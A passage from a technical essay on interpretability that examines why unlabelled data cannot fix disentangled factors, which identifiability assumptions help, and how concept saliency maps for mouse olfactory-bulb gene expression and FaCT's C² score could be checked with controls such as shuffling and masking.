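The penalty is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that share no pixels. On dSprites, the best model trained with the penalty had a disentanglement score of about 0.90, compared with 0.82 for the best model without it. The score measures how reliably one can tell from the codes which factor the experimenter held fixed.

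The penalty rewarded separate maps, so the greater separation after training isn't evidence that the factors occupy separate regions. For the bar, the penalty would favour the wrong code. With absolute maps on the same scale, the position and width units get the maximum penalty of 1. If one unit were L and the other R, the penalty would be 0, even though moving or widening the bar would change both units.

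The higher score is some evidence that the penalty helps in practice, but the comparison is between the best results. A later study trained the same baseline method on dSprites ten times and found that it averaged 0.74 on this score, with a standard deviation of 0.10, so a gain of 0.08 could come largely from chance variation between runs.

### Why unlabelled images can't settle the factors

The L and R code describes every bar completely, just as position and width do, so we need a reason to call one pair of numbers the true factors. Locatello and colleagues prove that unlabelled data alone can't provide that reason.

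They prove that two or more statistically independent factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways into new factors that have exactly the same joint distribution, although each new factor depends on all the old ones. A generator that undoes the mixing before drawing the image produces the same images as the original generator, equally often. The images alone therefore don't determine which set of factors produced them, so a method that learns only from the images must have units that are entangled with respect to at least one of the sets.

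The simplest example is a rotation. Suppose L and R vary independently around 0.5, approximately following bell curves with a variance of 0.01. We can rotate the code by 45 degrees:

```
u  =  (R − L)/√2      variance  =  (0.01 + 0.01)/2  =  0.01
v  =  (R + L)/√2      variance  =  (0.01 + 0.01)/2  =  0.01
covariance of u and v  =  (variance of R − variance of L)/2  =  0
```

For normal distributions, zero covariance means that u and v are also independent. Apart from their scale, u is position and v is width, so drawing the two ends at random produces the same collection of bars as drawing position and width at random. Each unit's map marks one end if the units encode the ends, and both ends if they encode position and width. All four maps are faithful to their units, but the images can't show which pair of maps displays the "real" factors.

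The theorem also covers factors that don't follow bell curves, although the mixing is then more complicated than a rotation. Disentanglement can still succeed, but Locatello and colleagues conclude that it requires assumptions about both the model and the data, and that researchers should state them.

Their experiments suggest the problem matters in practice. They found no measure computed without labels, such as reconstruction error, that reliably identified the well-disentangled models. Choosing training settings on a labelled dataset and using them on another didn't help much either. When both the dataset and the disentanglement measure changed, the chosen settings did at least as well as random ones in only 55% of trials.

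### Assumptions that can settle them

Later researchers have studied which assumptions are enough to make the factors identifiable. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) defines an identifiable method as one that provably recovers the true factors given sufficient data, apart from harmless differences such as order and scale.

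Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, study an encoder that somebody has already trained and look for concept directions in its codes. They prove results for two criteria:

- **Disjoint gradients:** no pixel affects more than one concept.
- **Orthogonal gradients:** the dot product of any two concepts' gradients is zero. The relative strengths of the gradients must also differ between at least two images.

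In one dataset of program-drawn images, three bars changed colour and a fourth moved, so each factor had its own pixels. Only the disjoint criterion recovered these factors perfectly. In a second program-drawn dataset, a single bar changed in colour, width and vertical position, and only the orthogonal criterion worked. These results show that a method can recover factors that share pixels, but that it finds the wrong directions if its assumption is wrong.

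For the bar with two ends, the disjoint criterion selects L and R, whose gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The orthogonal criterion doesn't single out L and R, because position and width also satisfy it: (−1/2)(1) + (1/2)(1) = 0. The extra condition about the gradients' strengths doesn't hold, because the gradients are the same for every bar. Leemann and colleagues give a similar example, in which one could divide the sky into left and right halves or into upper and lower ones.

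In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) resolve this kind of ambiguity by looking at which combinations of values occur. They assume that the factors change the image in orthogonal directions, with a further technical condition on how these directions vary, and that every value of one factor can occur with every value of the others. The factors may still be statistically dependent. Suppose the data contain every position from −0.25 to 0.25 with every width from 0.5 to 1.5. L and R can then each reach 1, but not together, because that would require a width of 2. The factors must therefore be position and width. If L and R instead vary freely from 0 to 1, the widest bar occurs only in the central position, so the factors must be L and R.

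Simon and colleagues present this as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but it is compatible with the theorem because it adds the kind of assumptions that Locatello and colleagues said were necessary. It is much less clear whether real photographs meet these assumptions than whether dSprites does, since dSprites includes every combination of its factors by design.

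The result also helps explain why VAEs disentangle. A VAE's encoder adds independent noise to each latent unit, which favors units that change the image in orthogonal directions. When Simon and colleagues allowed the noise to be correlated across units, a disentanglement score that ranges from 0 to 1 fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D.

The standard VAEs also scored poorly on dSprites, where the best of the three types tested, the TC-VAE, averaged 0.30. Crabbé and van der Schaar's models may differ, but their units could well have mixed several factors too. That would make the units' maps hard to interpret even if each factor had its own pixels.

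Additional information can replace some of these assumptions. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews results in which the researcher observes another variable, such as a label, that changes the distribution of the factors strongly enough. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) instead restricts how the factors produce the data and assumes little about their distribution.

Joshi and colleagues use pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts but not in all of them. They assume that a language model represents the concepts linearly, and look for a set of concepts that describes each difference with as few changes as possible. If pairs of bars often differed only in width, this rule would favour position and width over L and R, because L and R would both change in those pairs. The rule can't separate two concepts that always change together.

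### Naming a direction

Even an identifiable method only recovers a unit that follows some factor, possibly reversed or on a different scale, so a person still has to find out what the factor is. Leemann and colleagues found a direction in a bird classifier that ran from white birds to black birds, and matched it to a labelled attribute for white plumage. Naming a unit from the bright area of its map is much riskier, because bright ends in the map could mean either position or width.

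A concept vector computed from labelled examples avoids the ambiguity about rotation. If wide bars have average codes of (0.7, 0.7) and narrow bars (0.3, 0.3), the difference of means is (0.4, 0.4) and the concept score is 0.4 · (L + R). Using u and v instead of L and R changes the maps of single units, but it rotates the codes and the concept vector together, so the concept score and its map stay the same. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that their label-free maps, which explain the whole code, also stay the same under rotation.

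Labels still don't specify which region of the image belongs to the concept. If bars on the right have an average code of (0.3, 0.7) and bars on the left have an average code of (0.7, 0.3), the concept vector for "on the right" is (−0.4, 0.4). The saliency maps for "on the right" and "wide" are both correct, and their absolute values are identical.

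## Gene expression in mouse brain tissue, where no attribute labels exist

Brocki and Chung also made concept saliency maps for gene activity in a slice of a mouse's olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first processes smells. These data have neither attribute labels nor known generating factors.

Ståhl, Salmén and colleagues (2016) published the data in *Visualization and analysis of gene expression in tissue sections by spatial transcriptomics*. They laid thin slices of tissue on glass slides with a grid of spots, each 100 micrometres wide. The spots capture RNA, which cells copy from their active genes, and attach a barcode that records its position, so the RNA from each gene can be counted at each spot. The slice Brocki and Chung used covers 267 spots and has counts for up to 16,573 genes.

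They treated each gene as one image, in which a bright pixel is a spot where that gene is very active. They arranged the counts in a 32 by 32 grid, normalized each gene separately, and trained a small VAE with a latent code of 20 numbers.

### Three layers and three genes

The olfactory bulb consists of nested layers. The gene Penk is most active in the granular cell layer on the inside, Doc2g in the glomerular layer further out, and Kctd12 in the outermost layer. For each of these genes, Brocki and Chung correlated its code with that of every other gene, then averaged the codes of the 50 genes with the highest correlations. This average was the concept vector for the gene's layer.

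They then made maps for three more genes, Itm2b, Syt7 and Apoe, each with the vector for one layer. They judged by eye that the maps highlighted the spots in the corresponding layers. The map for Itm2b, for example, mostly highlighted the granular cell layer and barely showed the outer layers.

When Brocki and Chung ran the three vectors through the decoder, they got pictures of the three layers. Random codes would not produce these pictures, so this is reasonable evidence that the VAE gives similar codes to genes with similar spatial patterns. High correlations alone would not show that the 50 genes belong together. Even if each code were 20 random numbers, the 50 genes most correlated with Penk, out of 16,572, would still have correlations of about 0.6 or more.

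### Agreement that was built in

The maps are much weaker evidence. The vector for the granular cell layer is an average of genes that resemble Penk, and Penk is active in that layer. A map that shows the layer may therefore only be reproducing the pattern used to build the vector.

A small invented example has four spots, two in the inner layer and two in the outer layer. The encoder passes the counts on unchanged, and the vector for the inner layer is (1, 1, 0.2, 0.2):

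| Test gene | Its own expression | Gradient map | Value × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active in the inner layer | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0.2, 0.2) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Active in the outer layer | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0.2, 0.2) | (0, 0, 0.2, 0.2) |
| No layer pattern | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0.2, 0.2) | (1, 0, 0.2, 0) |

For the inner gene, all three pictures mark the inner layer. The gradient map is correct because the score depends most on those spots, but it would look the same for any gene. A method that favours bright inputs, such as rectified gradient, can reproduce the gene's own expression. For the outer gene, the product becomes (0, 0, 1, 1) when software rescales it so that the brightest spot is white, which only shows where the gene is expressed.

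Brocki and Chung show only matched pairs, like the first row. They also don't say whether Itm2b, Syt7 and Apoe were among the genes in the vectors.

Their vectors have another weakness, which is that they are plain averages, with no subtraction. Suppose every gene's code contains a part b for the outline of the tissue, and inner-layer genes add a part a:

```
plain average of 50 inner-layer genes        =  b + a
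the same, minus the average of other genes   =  a
```

With the plain average, a map for "granular cell layer" is partly a map of "tissue".

In later work on gene models, importance scores have also tended to be higher for bright inputs, which here means more active genes. Meng-Lin, Ung and colleagues (2023), in *SPIN-AI*, trained networks to predict a spot's position in a skin tumour from its gene activity, then scored each gene's importance. Because the scores correlated with the genes' average activity, the team added a second score, averaged only over the spots where a gene had some importance. *Learning chemical sensitivity reveals mechanisms of cellular response* (2024) found a similar correlation in a model that predicts how cells respond to drugs. Neither correlation proves that the scores are wrong, because very active genes may also be informative.

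Gene importance scores can miss silent genes, just as saliency maps miss black pixels. *STEM enables mapping of single-cell and spatial transcriptomics data with transfer learning* (2024) explains a spatial model with integrated gradients, starting from a cell in which every gene is silent. A silent gene therefore gets zero importance, even if the model uses its silence to place the cell outside the granular layer.

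### Checks on the same slice

The easiest check is to make a map for every gene with every layer's vector, which gives nine maps instead of three. If Itm2b's map looks the same with all three vectors, it isn't specific to a layer. If one vector gives the same map for all three genes, that map comes from the vector and the encoder.

Shuffling the test gene's counts among the 267 spots would further separate the explanations. If the map still shows the inner layer with the same encoder and vector, that pattern can't have come from the gene. A map that follows the shuffled bright spots mostly reproduces the gene's expression. But a shuffled gene looks like random noise, so the encoder may respond to it in unusual ways.

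Researchers already use shuffled genes to test statistical methods that search for spatial patterns. *Dimension-agnostic and granularity-based spatially variable gene identification using BSP* (2023) made simulated datasets from olfactory bulb data, each with 1,000 patterned genes and 9,000 shuffled ones. Images from these datasets could also serve as controls for saliency maps.

Real genes that seem unpatterned are a less certain control, because methods disagree about which genes those are. On olfactory bulb data, *Non-parametric modelling of temporal and spatial counts data from RNA-seq experiments* (2021) found 1,096 patterned genes with its own method and 67 with an older one, which rose to 345 after an error in the older program was corrected. The layers also differ in how densely cells are packed, and Ståhl and colleagues found that the amount of RNA per spot varied by layer. A gene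 that is equally active in every cell could therefore look brighter in a dense layer, and a vector for "granular cell layer" might partly represent cell density.

Leaving the test gene out of the vector is good practice but would make little difference to the test, because one gene contributes only 2% of an average of 50 and the other 49 have the same pattern. Choosing the test genes from earlier laboratory work, before looking at their codes, would be better.

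Any numerical comparison of the maps should include only the measured spots, because the other 757 cells of the grid, 74% of the image, contain no measurement and can inflate correlations. Suppose those cells hold zeros, and two genes have unrelated patterns inside the tissue, each with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Their correlation is 0 over the measured spots but about 0.75 over the whole grid.

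Brocki and Chung report none of these checks. The checks need no new data, and all of them can reuse the trained VAE and the existing vectors, except the one that leaves out the test gene.

### Boundaries, other slices and the laboratory

The tissue's visible layers can partly replace the missing labels, because someone can draw their boundaries on a photograph of the stained slice without looking at the gene counts. In *SDePER*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) did nearly this with olfactory bulb data, marking four layers from the stained image and measuring how well the predicted cell types matched them. They also treated the activity of four marker genes, including Penk, as ground truth. For a concept vector built from Penk, only the layer boundaries would be independent evidence.

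With such boundaries, one could calculate the share of each map that lies in the right layer. One should also calculate this share for the gene's own expression. If Itm2b's counts already fall mostly in the granular cell layer, a map needs a larger share there than the counts have to show that it adds anything.

Measuring a second slice tests whether a pattern comes from the tissue or from one measurement. *STAREG* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared slices from two mice, and one slice has the same 16,573 genes as Brocki and Chung's data. It found 1,156 genes with spatial patterns in both slices and sorted them into three groups, which matched the glomerular, mitral and granular layers. *JUMP* (2023) compared another slice with data from a newer measuring technology and found 807 genes with patterns in both. The layer patterns are therefore real, but neither study made saliency maps.

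The 12 published slices all have different orientations (*STANCE*, 2025), so repeating the maps on a second slice would require a researcher to align the slices or train a new VAE for each.

The extra work is worthwhile because results from held-out parts of the same slice can mislead. In *Impact of data quality on deep learning prediction of spatial transcriptomics*, Hallinan, Lucas and Fan (2026) trained networks to predict gene activity from photographs of breast tumours. Filling in missing counts with statistical estimates made the predictions more accurate on held-out patches of the same slice but less accurate on a separate slice.

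Hallinan and colleagues also made Grad-CAM maps for two genes and judged them by eye. The maps highlighted cells and nuclei in sharp photographs and became diffuse in blurred ones. An edge detector would probably do the same, so this is weak evidence that the maps show what the network uses. Hallinan and colleagues used the second slice to test the predictions, not the maps.

The olfactory bulb experiment starts from gene counts by Ståhl and colleagues, who compared their counts for Penk, Doc2g and Kctd12 with in situ hybridization, a laboratory test that stains a gene's RNA in the tissue. The patterns agreed. The same test on Itm2b would show where that gene is active, but not which spots affect the VAE's concept score.

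*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) used data from experiments that turn down individual genes to test whether features from two single-cell models, Geneformer and scGPT, capture how genes control each other. The features were well organised biologically but contained little information about regulation. Genes that are active together don't necessarily control one another, so a convincing map of a layer of brain tissue wouldn't show that the marked genes form or maintain it.

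### Concepts that nobody has defined

The layers of the olfactory bulb have names and visible boundaries, but concepts that a method finds by itself may have no name and no outline to compare their maps with. For such concepts, *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that measures whether a concept's map marks similar things in different photographs.

Their network classifies photographs using concepts found by a sparse autoencoder, up to 16,384 per layer. Outlines drawn by people fit these concepts badly. For example, one concept was the white stripe on a dog's face, but the available outlines covered only larger parts of the dog. Another was a ship's mast, which had no outline.

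The score, called C², relies on a second network, DINOv2, a newer version of the DINO image encoder. DINOv2 gives a list of numbers for each patch of a photograph, and another program sharpens these into a list for each pixel. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues then combine them with the concept's map:

```
e(I)         =  sum over pixels of  (map value) × (DINOv2's numbers for that pixel)
consistency  =  sum over pairs of different images I, J of  S(I) · S(J) · cos(e(I), e(J))
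C² score     =  average consistency of all concepts  −  consistency of a random concept
```

The map values in each image sum to 1, so e(I) is an average of DINOv2's numbers over the marked region. S(I) is the strength of the concept in image I, scaled to sum to 1 over all images, so images that activate the concept strongly count more.

For example, suppose DINOv2 gives the vector (1, 0) for wheels and (0, 1) for sky. If one map lies entirely on a wheel and another lies 80% on a wheel and 20% on the sky, their average vectors are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2), and the cosine similarity is 0.97. If one map lies entirely on a wheel and the other entirely on the sky, the similarity is 0.

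The random concept has a random map on every image. Its consistency was 0.0005 over photographs of all kinds but averaged 0.40 within a single class, because DINOv2 tends to produce somewhat similar features for any two regions from pictures of the same kind of object. A raw consistency of 0.45 would therefore be far above the random baseline for a concept that appears in many classes, but only slightly above the average baseline for one found in a single class, such as school buses.

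Subtracting the baseline fixes this problem but creates a smaller one. A perfect concept within one class can score at most about 0.6 on average, while a perfect shared concept can score almost 1. This puts methods that search for concepts class by class at a disadvantage. A fairer score might divide the improvement over the baseline by the largest possible improvement.

In the last block of a ResNet-50, the concepts from *FaCT* scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the network's individual channels. Both sets of concepts are shared across classes, so the different ceilings don't affect this comparison.

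### Why a second model is a weaker standard

A high score shows that the maps mark regions with similar DINOv2 features, but these may not be the regions that drive the concept. If a concept responds to wheels but its maps always mark the sky above the car, the similarity between the maps is 1, as high as for maps that always mark the wheel.

DINOv2 may also fail to capture a difference that matters to the concept. If it gave nearly the same numbers to red and blue cloth, a concept that mixed the two would look consistent. If it separated two things that the concept rightly treats as one, a good concept would get a low score. Two networks trained on similar photographs can also make the same mistake. A planted square avoids this problem because its position doesn't depend on any network. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that the limits of DINOv2 for this purpose are an open question.

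In a survey comparing the score with human judgement, 38 people rated how interpretable and consistent concepts looked, from 1 to 5. For concepts from a late layer, every participant's ranking correlated positively with the ranking by score, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 participants. This supports the score as a measure of what people find coherent. The survey doesn't test whether the maps highlight the right pixels, because the participants couldn't know which pixels had activated the concept.

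The score would be even less informative for the olfactory bulb. All the gene images show the same slice, so a map that always marked the inner layer would cover the same tissue every time. If the similarity were computed from a second network's output on the photograph of that slice, such a map would score 1 for every pair of genes. The random baseline wouldn't correct this, because it uses a different random map for each image.

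### Tests that need no labels

Researchers can test whether a concept matters to the network's output without naming it. Using 400 photographs, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of their calculated contribution to the predicted class. The class score fell faster than when they ranked the concepts by two other measures of importance. Part of the fall in the earlier layers came from deleting a few concepts that were active in every photograph, but the score still fell faster with the contribution ranking when they protected these concepts from deletion.

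This supports the contributions of the concepts, not their maps. *FaCT* uses a kind of network in which a concept's pixel contributions add up exactly to its activation, but different maps can add up to the same activation. If the activation is x1 · x2, for example, one could credit all of it to pixel 1 by treating x2 as the weight, or all of it to pixel 2 by treating x1 as the weight. Masking pixels and tracking the concept's activation would test the map directly.

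One can also retrain the method and check whether the same concepts return. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues changed how many concepts could be active at once, the resulting sets of concepts had stability scores of 0.76 in an early layer and 0.70 in a late one. They compare this with a score of 0.5 that other researchers reported for the same type of autoencoder, though with different networks and data. A concept that disappears on retraining is a poor candidate for a discovery, but one that returns may still reflect the method's assumptions, because unlabelled data alone don't determine the true factors.

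For the olfactory bulb, the masking test would replace a gene's counts in the spots marked by the saliency map with the gene's average over the slice, then measure how far the concept score falls. It would do the same for an equal number of random spots within the tissue and for the spots where the gene is most active. If masking the marked spots lowered the score more than masking the most active ones, the map would contain information that the gene's expression image doesn't. The concept could still be cell density rather than a layer, and only evidence other than the counts could determine which it is.
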